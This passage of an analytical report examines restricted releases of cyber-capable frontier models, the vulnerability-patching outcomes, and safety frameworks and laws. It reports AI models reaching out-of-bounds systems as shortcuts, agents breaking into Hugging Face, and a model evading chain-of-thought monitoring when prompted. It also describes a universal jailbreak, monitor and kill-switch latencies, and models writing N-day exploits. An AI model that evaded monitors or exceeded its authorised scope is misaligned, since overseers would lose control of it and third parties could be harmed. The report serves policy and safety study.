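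Astra came out on 3 September. Organisations in Daybreak got it first, and paying customers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The rollout to the cheapest eligible ChatGPT plan began a day later, but only in tools for longer tasks and programming. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the process "messy", and the company offered paying users extra usage for each day they waited. Notebookcheck's *GPT-6 Astra is on ChatGPT Plus, but only in Work and Codex* cites computing capacity as a further reason for the staged rollout.

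Ordinary users could ask Astra to check code for security problems but not to create exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*. A small group of testers had access to the advanced functions, and Daybreak Blue members were to get it later. OpenAI warned that its safeguards would sometimes stop legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* adds that the company acknowledged the drawback for organisations trying to fix their own security flaws.

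OpenAI had two kinds of evidence that these limits would hold. One was a set of tests that tried to trick models into giving forbidden hacking help. Astra refused 91.5% of these requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The classifiers and account checks would have to catch the other 8.5%.

The second test checked whether the model would act without permission. OpenAI set very hard hacking tasks among other systems that a model could attack as a shortcut. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its normal safeguards, tried this in 56% of runs, and Astra never did.

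OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it sometimes did. This made Astra harder to monitor just as OpenAI was relying more on monitors. Astra's good behaviour in the shortcut test is somewhat reassuring, since monitors matter less if a model doesn't try to break the rules, but OpenAI cannot be sure Astra will behave as well in situations the tests did not include.

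### GPT-6 Cyber and the spread of access tiers

OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra trained for authorised security research, on 5 November. It was the company's fourth specialist security model of the year and also had a Critical rating. Only selected Daybreak Red customers could use it at first. OpenAI planned to include all Red customers over the following weeks (Shao, 2026, *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*). On the day of the release, OpenAI also opened early access to Astra for defensive work to more organisations and to individual researchers.

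TrustList's *GPT-6-Cyber* (2026) says that to get GPT-6 Cyber, an organisation had to belong to Daybreak Red, get separate approval for the model, and make its staff log in with more than one form of identification. By default, API requests also had to come from networks OpenAI had approved. These rules make it harder for a thief with a stolen password to use the model, but they can't stop an approved employee from misusing it.

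After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI also tried to stop the model itself from going outside an agreed target. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber* (Riley, 2026) describes a test in which the model faces a hard task alongside other services that are easy to attack. Without safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber went out of bounds in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. With safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber stayed in bounds in every run.

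It is unclear how much extra ability OpenAI was restricting. The company says that GPT-6 Cyber beats Astra on most cyber tasks, while Irregular found the two broadly comparable except on long tasks with many steps. If Irregular is right, approved customers mainly gained a model that does work the public version of Astra refuses.

After releasing GPT-6 Cyber, OpenAI began opening the older GPT-5.6-Cyber to everyone in Daybreak Red. Each new model started with a small group while its predecessor moved to a larger one. This arrangement lets a developer share an ability without giving it to everyone, but the developer has to vet many users and keep checking them.

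By then, access tiers were no longer unusual. When Google launched Gemini 4 Argon in September, it gave vetted defenders access first. In early October, Anthropic merged Project Glasswing into its existing Cyber Verification Program, which it rebuilt with three levels of access.

### Models that stayed inside the company

A developer can also decide not to release a model. In August, Anthropic disclosed that an internal model, "Model 2", was noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many of the company's own tasks. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that staff used both models heavily for coding, agent work and producing data. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2 and described it as one of many exploratory versions it trains in its normal research.

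Anthropic said the improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. But the company was less confident in its assessment than in earlier ones because its most concrete tests no longer registered gains in ability. When a company's tests have this limitation, a model could make a large jump and the tests might show only a modest one.

Keeping Model 2 inside Anthropic prevents outsiders from misusing it but does little to reduce the risk that it takes harmful actions itself. That risk depends on what the model can access and how closely staff watch it. In the same report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the danger from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent security incidents.

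On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company was delaying its latest model by six weeks, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). Anthropic had found that its classifiers for detecting misuse were not good enough for more capable models. It also delayed giving its own staff full use of a frontier model while it continued testing and improved its monitoring. Amodei warned that the release could slip further if progress was unsatisfactory by January.

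In June, Anthropic had made Fable 5's classifiers block more harmless requests so that it could release the model quickly. When it faced a similar problem in November, it chose to wait for better classifiers. Waiting costs the company sales but spares customers a model that keeps interrupting legitimate work.

The limits on staff are also a change from February, when Anthropic's employees began using an early Mythos Preview after a 24-hour review. Amodei also announced that outside evaluators, including METR, now work inside the company with access similar to employees', and that Anthropic will try waiting two weeks before using a new frontier model to help train the next one.

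The table counts each duration from the announcement or order that began the restriction.

| Model | What triggered the restriction | Stages of access | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | Fear of fake news and spam | Four sizes, smallest first | 9 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Exploit writing and zero-days | About 50 organisations on 7 April, about 200 after the 2 June expansion | 9 weeks until the public got Fable 5 |
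| Claude Mythos 5 | US order after a report of a bypass in Fable 5 | Offline from 12 June, some US organisations from 26 June | 14 days for the first users to return |
| Claude Fable 5 | The same US order | Offline from 12 June, worldwide access from 1 July | 19 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | US government request | About 20 customers on 26 June, public release on 9 July | 13 days |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI could not rule out Critical cyber ability | Stricter internal rules from 7 August, Daybreak organisations on 3 September, paying users from 4 September | 27 days until first release, longer for advanced cyber functions |
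| GPT-6 Cyber | Critical rating | Selected Daybreak Red customers on 5 November, all Red customers to follow | No end date for the limit to vetted users |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | None, as Anthropic built it for research | Anthropic staff only | No release planned |
| Anthropic's delayed model | Misuse classifiers below the company's standard | Public release postponed on 30 November | 6 weeks, possibly longer |

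## Did restricted release give defenders useful time?

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview so that defenders could fix important flaws before attackers had a similar model. For any one flaw, the plan worked if

review time + repair time + installation time < time until attackers have a similar model

with both sides counted from the day a defender finds the flaw. Suppose review takes three weeks, repair two and installation three. A nine-week restriction is then long enough for a flaw that a defender finds on the first day, but too short for one found two weeks later.

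### How long it took others to catch up

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched the early checkpoint of Mythos Preview on AISI's expert hacking tasks within weeks, although later tests showed that the April version was much better at writing exploits. GPT-5.5 was already generally available, and its safeguards were weak at first. The Decoder reports that AISI developed a universal jailbreak in six hours, and that it worked on every malicious hacking request in the test. OpenAI then updated the safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version.

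The table lists later models that brought comparable or nearby abilities to more people.

| Model | Available from | Weeks after 7 April | Form of access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 9 | Public, with safeguards against hacking |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 July | 13 | Public, with safeguards against hacking |
| GLM-5.3 | Late August | About 20 | Open weights |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November | 30 | Open weights |

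Open-weight models matter most here because an attacker can run them without supervision. AISI based its estimate of a 4-to-7-month lag on two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. CAISI, the US government's testing body, reached a similar figure. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on 16 June, had similar hacking ability to Opus 4.6, which came out in February.

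Some security writers concluded in June that restricting Mythos no longer made sense. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) pointed to a warning from the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the US, UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. Saxe argued in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that criminals need help with many different tasks, and that a capable model running on their own computers could provide it.

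Saxe's point about criminals is good, but it doesn't make the restriction pointless. Opus 4.6 almost never finished an exploit in the Firefox test, so an open model at its level lacked the main ability that Anthropic was withholding.

GLM-5.3 came closer to matching Mythos Preview. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai trained it to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. It scored 84.5% on CyberGym, slightly above Mythos Preview's 83%. But CyberGym is nearly saturated and doesn't test exploit writing, so the score doesn't show that GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview at writing exploits. Z.ai held the weights back for two weeks while selected security partners tested the model, then released them under a licence that lets anyone use them (*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*).

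Moonshot, another Chinese developer, tried to make its open model less useful to attackers by removing cyberattack material from the training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reports that this lowered Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Its predecessor scored 33%, so most of the gain remained after filtering, as we would expect if hacking skill comes largely from general coding ability. AISI's lag estimate doesn't cover this model, and one hacking score isn't enough to calculate a new estimate.

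Once people have downloaded a model's weights, its developer can't switch the model off, add a classifier or ban a user. Anthropic took Mythos 5 offline as soon as it received the government's order in June, which Z.ai could not have done with GLM-5.3 after August. Users can also retrain open weights, so someone could teach Kimi K3.1 Pro the material that Moonshot left out.

Attackers who could defeat a public model's safeguards therefore had to wait roughly 9 to 13 weeks for an ability like Mythos Preview's, while those who needed a model without safeguards had to wait until late August at the earliest.

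### What defenders found and fixed

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that maintainers had fully patched less than 1% of the flaws it had found. Anthropic has since published running totals for open-source software. Openwall (2026) quoted these totals in May, and KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis, examined them in November.

| Open-source software | 22 May | 2 November |
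|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched | 97 | 629 |
| Patched share of reported flaws | 6% | 12% |

The patched share doubled but stayed low. Anthropic (2026) stopped counting many duplicate reports in November, which may explain part of the increase.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) interprets the same data much more harshly. The security company's report counts only 217 fixes among the 37,966 findings, or 0.6%, and only 15 new fixes since early September. KIberblick confirmed the numbers but disagreed with the interpretation. The 217 are entries that Anthropic's public ledger marks as "fixed", while the 629 include every fix that maintainers have released, whether or not they replied to Anthropic.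 That broader count was 421 in September, so maintainers had patched about 200 more flaws by November.

The 37,966 findings are also a poor basis for a percentage, because they include every suspected flaw the model reported, before anyone had checked it. VulnCheck treats about 1,650 duplicates as a sign that other people found the flaws first, but Anthropic defines a duplicate in the ledger as a flaw that Anthropic itself had listed twice.

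VulnCheck is right that many findings wait a long time. By November, outside security firms had reviewed only about 6,400 of them, roughly 17%. The firms judged 94.2% of those to be real, a figure that includes duplicates and flaws that maintainers chose not to fix. Anthropic says human review limits the pace. In the meantime, maintainers sometimes patch flaws before Anthropic reports them, and *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) identifies 18 such cases.

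Many of the flaws are also less serious than Claude rated them. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical severity, while the maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

Reporting and patching did not go much faster for serious flaws, meaning those in the top two severity classes. By 22 May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 that Anthropic had reported. A patch took two weeks on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they couldn't keep up. Anthropic had yet to report another 827 confirmed serious flaws.

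Companies that used the model on their own software had an easier job because they did not need volunteers to fix it. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, put more than five times its usual number of patches into one release. Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026).

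The largest total is for Glasswing's partners, which verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Open-source scanning added 5,500, and more than 33,000 of the combined total had a serious rating by October. Anthropic believes the true impact is at least five times higher because only some partners answered its survey. But the survey total counts the flaws partners found, not those they fixed, and the plan depended on fixing them.

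Public records are a better guide to repairs, since large software companies normally publish a flaw when they release its fix. At the 21 notable organisations that Epoch AI follows, the number of serious flaws recorded in April and May was already far above its 2025 level. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) reports that June's figure was about 3.5 times the highest monthly figure before Mythos Preview. Epoch AI has since revised that earlier high from about 440 to about 490, so the exact multiple is uncertain.

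Spending on finding flaws rose at the same time, and Epoch AI (2026) thinks growing interest in this work may explain part of the spike. Differences in reporting also add noise to the data. For example, the Linux project began publishing records for thousands of old bug fixes in 2024 (Epoch AI, 2026). If anything, that raised the 2025 baseline and made this year's increase look smaller.

### From a published fix to an installed one

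A fix protects a computer only after someone installs it. Until then it can help attackers, who compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Turning that knowledge into an exploit used to take specialists weeks. The WannaCry attack of 2017, for instance, came 59 days after Microsoft released the fix.

*Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) measured how much of this work models can now do. An N-day is a publicly known flaw that some users have not yet patched. The team gave several Claude models 18 fixes for the part of Firefox that runs web-page code and 21 for the core of Windows, without the Windows source code.

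| Model | Working exploits from 18 Firefox fixes | Working exploits from 21 Windows fixes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2 | 0 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 8 | 8 |

Mythos Preview wrote its first Firefox exploit in under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. Mozilla's fixes appear in its public code before the update reaches users, by a median of 19 days in this sample. An attacker with Mythos Preview could therefore have had an exploit 18 days before Mozilla released the update.

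The eight Windows exploits cost $15,700 in API credits, or about $2,000 each. Microsoft's automatic update service typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of a company's devices, and forces a restart only on day 11. The team estimates that the model would have finished all eight exploits before any of those devices received the patch.

A real attack is harder than these tests. The team ran Firefox's JavaScript engine outside the full browser, and the Windows exploits work only for someone who already has an account on the machine. An attacker also has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection. Even so, the results show that attackers may no longer need weeks of scarce expert work to turn a published fix into an exploit.

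Restricting the model to vetted users gave everyone else longer to install fixes, a benefit that patch counts don't measure. Glasswing led to a large number of fixes, and attackers can learn from each one where a flaw was. Xiao and colleagues warn that medical devices and industrial control systems often follow fixed maintenance schedules, so a restriction of a few months may be too short for them.

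Defenders can't assume that a flaw will stay secret for long. Under Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), maintainers will have 30 days instead of 90 before Anthropic publishes a serious flaw, starting with reports made in January 2027. The company explains that if one model can find a flaw, another is increasingly likely to find it too.

Anthropic will publish full technical details of a vulnerability 30 days after a patch becomes available, instead of 45. This gives users less time to install the patch before the details are public, though an attacker with a model like Mythos Preview may not need them.

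### The PHP flaws of October 2026

On 21 October, the developers of PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had reported the flaws after audits that used OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026).

Word of the flaws leaked early. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) describes widespread fear that attackers with AI would exploit them before they were fixed. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. This was disruptive, but it gained time without depending on anyone having installed the fix.

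By 26 October, attackers had broken into a researcher's vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation (SC Media UK, 2026, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*). The hurried response may have prevented it, or the flaws may have been harder to use at scale than people feared.

Anthropic's restriction could not have prevented this emergency, because the researchers used other companies' models. The leak also shows that a secret shared with many defenders can get out before a fix is ready, which becomes more likely as a programme grows.

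The quiet first days are weak evidence about the following weeks. *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* (Matthews, 2026) mentions recent outages and cyberattacks in the US and elsewhere without giving a cause. They are not evidence that AI models made attacks worse, but it would be wrong to say that the year passed without serious attacks.

### Objections to restricted access

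Several critics think Anthropic exaggerated the danger. VulnCheck traces 442 recorded flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only 2 of them. This could mean that most of the flaws were of little use to attackers, that defenders fixed them in time, or that attackers lacked a model able to exploit them. The count doesn't show which explanation is right, and the tests of exploit writing are much stronger evidence that the ability was real.

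The security expert Bruce Schneier calls Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and complains that Anthropic asks for trust while withholding details (Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*). Anthropic keeps the details of unpatched flaws private to protect users, but it publishes a digital fingerprint of each open-source report so that outsiders can later confirm that the report existed and hasn't changed. A fingerprint doesn't show that a flaw is serious, and outsiders have no comparable way to check what partners found in their own software. Schneier's complaint therefore still holds for the partners' totals, which are by far the largest.

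Schneier also denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws. The evidence is unsettled, and Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that researchers could already find many of the same flaws without Mythos. But Anthropic's case for restricting Mythos rested heavily on the model's ability to exploit flaws, where it clearly led other models.

Restricting a model can also benefit its developer. The Decoder suggested in the spring that the slow rollout might be due to a shortage of computing power rather than safety concerns. That suspicion is reasonable, since Anthropic later limited Fable 5 for lack of capacity, but both motives could have played a part. Although a mixed motive doesn't make the restriction less useful to defenders, it gives outsiders a reason to ask for a clear condition for ending it, which Anthropic did not set in April.

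Small and foreign defenders have a stronger complaint. HaystackID, a data services company, observed that defenders outside Glasswing faced the same threat without access to the model. The launch partners included some of the world's richest technology companies, which already had large security teams. A hospital or a small software firm was less likely to get the model, even though it had more to gain from it. In June, the US government's order made this worse by cutting off foreign partners.

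Anthropic's main reply has been to widen access in stages. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced in August that business customers could have Mythos 5 scan their code, along with a $35 million fund for open-source security. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) explains that users of the scanner see the model's findings but cannot give it instructions directly. This is a sensible compromise, since a small company mostly needs to know what to fix and has little use for a tool that writes exploits. But the announcement came 19 weeks after the first partners got access and a week after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, so many defenders outside that first group got little or no head start over people who could use an open model.

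Safeguards can get in the way of defenders too. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5.5 at different levels of access on Irregular's CyScenarioBench. The Hacker News gives the results:

| Access to Opus 5.5 | Tasks blocked, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Ordinary user | 50 |
| Defense Access, for defensive work | 46 |
| Red Team Access, for authorised attack tests | 0 |

With Red Team Access, the model completed 34 tasks, the same number as with no safeguards. The tasks are complete attacks, which the Defense level (the middle row) is meant to block, so the results don't show how often that level stops someone from analysing a virus or confirming a flaw. They do show that a company that wants to test its own network by attacking it needs Red Team Access, and must wait for Anthropic to approve it.

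### What the restriction itself achieved

Most of the visible gains did not require restricting access. Anthropic could have given partners the same credits, outside reviewers and early warnings while selling Mythos Preview to everyone, which would have let more defenders search for flaws. Public models were already useful for this work. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched its Claude Security tool, businesses used the publicly available Opus 4.7 to patch over 2,100 flaws in their own code. Over a longer period, maintainers had patched only 97 of the open-source flaws that Anthropic reported. The speed of repair seems to have depended more on control over the code than on having the strongest model.

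The restriction itself kept a model that was unusually good at writing exploits away from unvetted users for about nine weeks, and then kept its hacking abilities behind safeguards. Among the models Xiao and colleagues tested, only Mythos Preview could turn a Windows patch into a full exploit. An attacker without access to it would have needed a skilled person or another company's model. The restriction probably delayed some attacks, but nobody has measured how many.

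The time was probably most useful to companies such as Mozilla, which control their own code and can update users automatically. If a flaw took two weeks to patch and the patch took a few more weeks to reach users, nine weeks was enough for such a company to fix the flaws it found early. Nine weeks was far too short to clear the open-source backlog, where about 88% of reported flaws had no recorded patch in November, seven months after the programme began.

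This judgement would be much firmer if Anthropic published how many serious flaws its partners had fixed by 9 June, when Fable 5 came out, and by 9 July, when OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to the public. If most of the serious flaws among the partners' 129,000 verified flaws had fixes by those dates, and users had installed them, that would show that defenders had used the time well.

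## What do safety frameworks and laws require after a jump?

The requirements in company policies and laws mostly depend on how capable a model is, regardless of how much it improved on its predecessor. How well they handle a jump depends on when a developer must test a model, what it must do if it can't rule out that the model has crossed a capability threshold, whether the rules cover internal use, and who can stop a release.

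### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks of a model that reaches High before deploying it. A model that reaches Critical also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never plans to release it.

A model reaches Critical in hacking if it can find zero-days of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and write working exploits for them without human help. It also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets, given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document the company wrote to meet its legal duties, defines its top hacking tier the same way.

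The word "many" leaves room for judgement. The expert tests of GPT-6 Astra covered one browser and one operating system, so OpenAI had to decide whether success on those two implied success on many others.

Before deployment, OpenAI runs automated tests and sets in advance the scores that would suggest a model may have crossed a threshold. Some tests can help rule this out, but a high score doesn't prove it, so the company also considers other evidence, such as work by expert testers and outside evaluators. It treats the result of one round of testing as a lower bound on a model's abilities, because better scaffolds and elicitation may reveal more. This is sensible after a jump, given how much scores in AISI's hacking tests rose with larger token budgets.

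OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out, as it did with Astra in August. It describes this as a precaution it has taken, which is weaker than a promise to do it every time. *OpenAI*, a Bloomberg news brief (Coulton, 2025), reported that the company was also planning as though new models could pose a "high" risk. Under that assumption, OpenAI should have safeguards ready for a jump to High, but it could still lack those needed for a jump to Critical.

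Under OpenAI's policy, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. The company's leadership can approve or reject its advice, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. Nobody outside the company can veto them. A large jump makes this arrangement harder to rely on, because leaders have more reason for caution but also more to gain from a quick release.

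The policy is also out of date, according to OpenAI. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the company is rewriting it, and that most of it dates from 2023, when many of the dangers were still theoretical.

### Safeguards from research to release

Most of the Preparedness Framework's requirements apply at deployment, but a model can cause harm before then, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promised to extend the framework across training as well as deployment, and described a new monitoring system for research.

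The system starts with small detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which look at the model's actions and reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If staff can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models use.

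OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop it. Under the August procedure, that decision could come up to an hour after the monitors detected something, and a model that is good at hacking could do a lot in that time.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides the company's safeguards into three stages. During research, OpenAI trains frontier models without live internet access and continually tests the containment with its strongest models. A model needs one review before it moves from research to staff use and another before public release. These reviews cover internal use much better than a check made only at release. If the tests at the first review detect a sharp jump, it can trigger stricter rules before most employees have the model.

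OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should also have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Industries such as aviation and nuclear power rely on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The paper treats a full safety case for AI training as a later goal, partly because models develop new and complex behaviour at each level of ability.

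Jumps make this problem worse because much of the evidence in a safety case comes from earlier models and checkpoints, and it proves less when the new model is further ahead of them. Under the Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI already has to record the foreseeable conditions in which its justification for accepting a risk may no longer hold. An unexpectedly high score on a hacking test would be an obvious condition to include.

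OpenAI and Anthropic now let outside assessors work inside their companies. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the assessors that will examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The pilot's rules cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. Johnson reports that SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture have joined METR at Anthropic.

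Embedded assessors can see a checkpoint long before outside testers can, so they are well placed to notice a jump between formal reviews. They can't make the developer act on what they find, so their main power probably comes from publishing a disagreement, which makes the publication rules especially important.

### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic (2026) describes its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary framework. Version 3 replaced a much stricter design earlier this year. The current version, 3.4, took effect on 8 July and was the third revision in about ten weeks.

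Earlier versions matched levels of ability to fixed sets of safeguards and committed Anthropic not to release a model without them. Version 3 instead asks for a "strong argument" that the risk is acceptable. Anthropic also dropped several other parts of the old policy:

- tests triggered by a set increase in effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with improvements in training methods
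- the category for hacking, which OpenAI and Google both kept
- the category for radiological and nuclear weapons
- the requirement to stay ready to pause

The new policy relies on Risk Reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. The company must also compare a new model with the last report when it releases the model, or within 30 days of realising that an internal model needs such a comparison. Staff could therefore use a much more capable model for a month before the written analysis exists. In its August report, Anthropic describes a separate review before internal use, which partly closes this gap.

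Anthropic has to make the case that a model is safe enough, so in principle any doubt about a threshold should count against the model. But Anthropic also decides whether its argument is strong. The chief executive and a designated safety officer normally make the decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must also approve if the argument depends heavily on competitors already posing similar risks.

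The main criticism of version 3 is that it sets no firm requirements that a model must meet before release. A developer under commercial pressure can usually write an argument for release that it finds convincing. The old safety levels were useful to outsiders because they constrained Anthropic in advance, or at least made it obvious when the company broke its commitments.

Anthropic defends its approach by arguing that a careful developer that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful one. It accepts a firmer duty to hold back when it is clearly ahead. Reports that don't automatically block a release also have an advantage, because the people writing them have less reason to play down the risks. But neither argument replaces a rule that would stop a release.

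Mythos Preview supports both sides of this debate. Version 3 has no threshold for hacking, so it did not require Anthropic to withhold the model for its hacking ability, which had caused the alarm. Anthropic restricted the model anyway, which suggests that a company can act responsibly without a rule. But Anthropic could also have released the model to everyone without breaking its policy.

Companies can also change their thresholds. By August, Anthropic had updated two, for the automation of AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. In version 3.0, a model reached the research threshold if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. Better definitions are welcome, but a threshold gives less protection if a company can change it when a model is close to reaching it.

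### Google DeepMind's early-warning tests

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* accounts more explicitly for progress between tests. The September 2025 version defines critical capability levels, at which a model could cause severe harm without stronger safeguards, and sets a lower alert threshold for early-warning tests. A model should trigger the alert before it has a serious chance of reaching the critical level by the next round of tests.

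In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro triggered the alert for hacking, although Google did not think the model had reached the critical level. The alert gave the company a reason to test more often and prepare safeguards. This approach suits gradual progress, but it fails if one model goes from below the alert to above the critical level before anyone tests it again.

In the first version of the framework, from 2024, Google aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of further training. The 2025 version commits only to regular tests, but it extends safety reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach certain capability levels in AI research. Google's own governance bodies make the decisions.

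### What the law adds

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, passed in 2025, mainly requires disclosure. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report by the time they deploy a new frontier model. They must also send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation, but the Act gives it no power to block a release.

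The Act makes a company's own promises partly enforceable, because breaking its published framework is a violation. This gives companies an incentive to promise less. OpenAI names its Frontier Governance Framework as its official framework under the Act and keeps its Preparedness Framework, which may go beyond what the law requires, as a separate document. OpenAI's clearest promise of safeguards during development is in the Preparedness Framework, so California would probably find that promise harder to enforce.

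OpenAI's legal framework also covers internal use "in some cases" only, where a model might get round human oversight. Its definition of the relevant risks includes any that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

The European Union's AI Act gives the European Commission power to restrict a general-purpose model or order its withdrawal or recall. These powers were scheduled to begin in August 2026. Developers can show that they meet the Act's safety duties by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Signatories must assess serious risks before putting a model on the market, and include a safety margin when deciding whether those risks are acceptable.

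OpenAI says that under the Code, it must update its report on a released model if it has good reason to think the case for accepting the risks no longer holds, for example because further training has materially changed the model's abilities. It also decides every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need an update. It can skip the update if a model's abilities haven't materially changed, if the model is similarly safe or safer, or if the company plans to release a more capable model in less than a month.

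The exemption for a coming release spares developers unnecessary paperwork on an old model. But during that month, the latest report describes a weaker model than the one the developer is about to release. OpenAI may run lighter tests between full assessments when it updates a model or suspects that the risks have changed.

Both laws use training compute to decide which models they cover. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and the California Act applies above 10²⁶. These thresholds easily cover the leading models, but they don't help identify a jump, because better training methods can sharply improve a model's hacking skill with little extra compute.

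A US executive order of June 2026 provides for voluntary government review of new models for up to 30 days. That is long enough for many useful tests, including METR's time-horizon evaluation. But a developer can decline the review and still release its model, and a review of an early checkpoint could miss later gains, as AISI's first tests of Mythos Preview did. The government used export controls to force Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline in June.

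| Rule | When must the developer test? | What if it can't rule out a threshold? | Does it cover internal use? | Who can stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Before deployment | OpenAI has treated the threshold as crossed | Safeguards during development at Critical | OpenAI's leadership |
| Anthropic's policy, version 3 | For reports every 3–6 months and for new models | Anthropic must argue that the risk is acceptable | Yes, with up to 30 days for a written comparison | Anthropic's leadership, sometimes with the board and trust |
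| Google DeepMind's framework (2025) | Regularly | An alert should come before the critical level | At some levels of ability in AI research | Google's governance bodies |
| EU Code and AI Act | Before sale, with later updates | The developer must include a safety margin | Partly | The developer or the European Commission |
| California's Act | As the developer's framework sets out | As the developer's framework sets out | Regular summaries to the state | The developer, though the state can issue fines |

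### A threshold can pass between tests

These rules all depend on developers noticing that a model is approaching a threshold in time to prepare, but none guarantees that they will. In July, OpenAI publicly released GPT-5.6 Sol, which it classified as below Critical. Four weeks later, it concluded that Astra might be Critical. A report every three or six months could easily have missed the change. OpenAI caught it because it was testing Astra during development.

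Even without a sharp jump, time horizons on hacking tasks grow four- to sevenfold in six months at the doubling times of 67 to 91 days that The Decoder reported. A model that seemed comfortably below a threshold at one review could pass it well before the next.

A model can also pass two thresholds at once. Suppose a developer's latest model is below High, and the next one reaches Critical. Under rules like OpenAI's, the new model needed strong safeguards throughout the later part of its training. If the developer runs its main tests at the end, it learns that the safeguards were needed only after that training is over. By then, the model may already have written code for the company's own systems.

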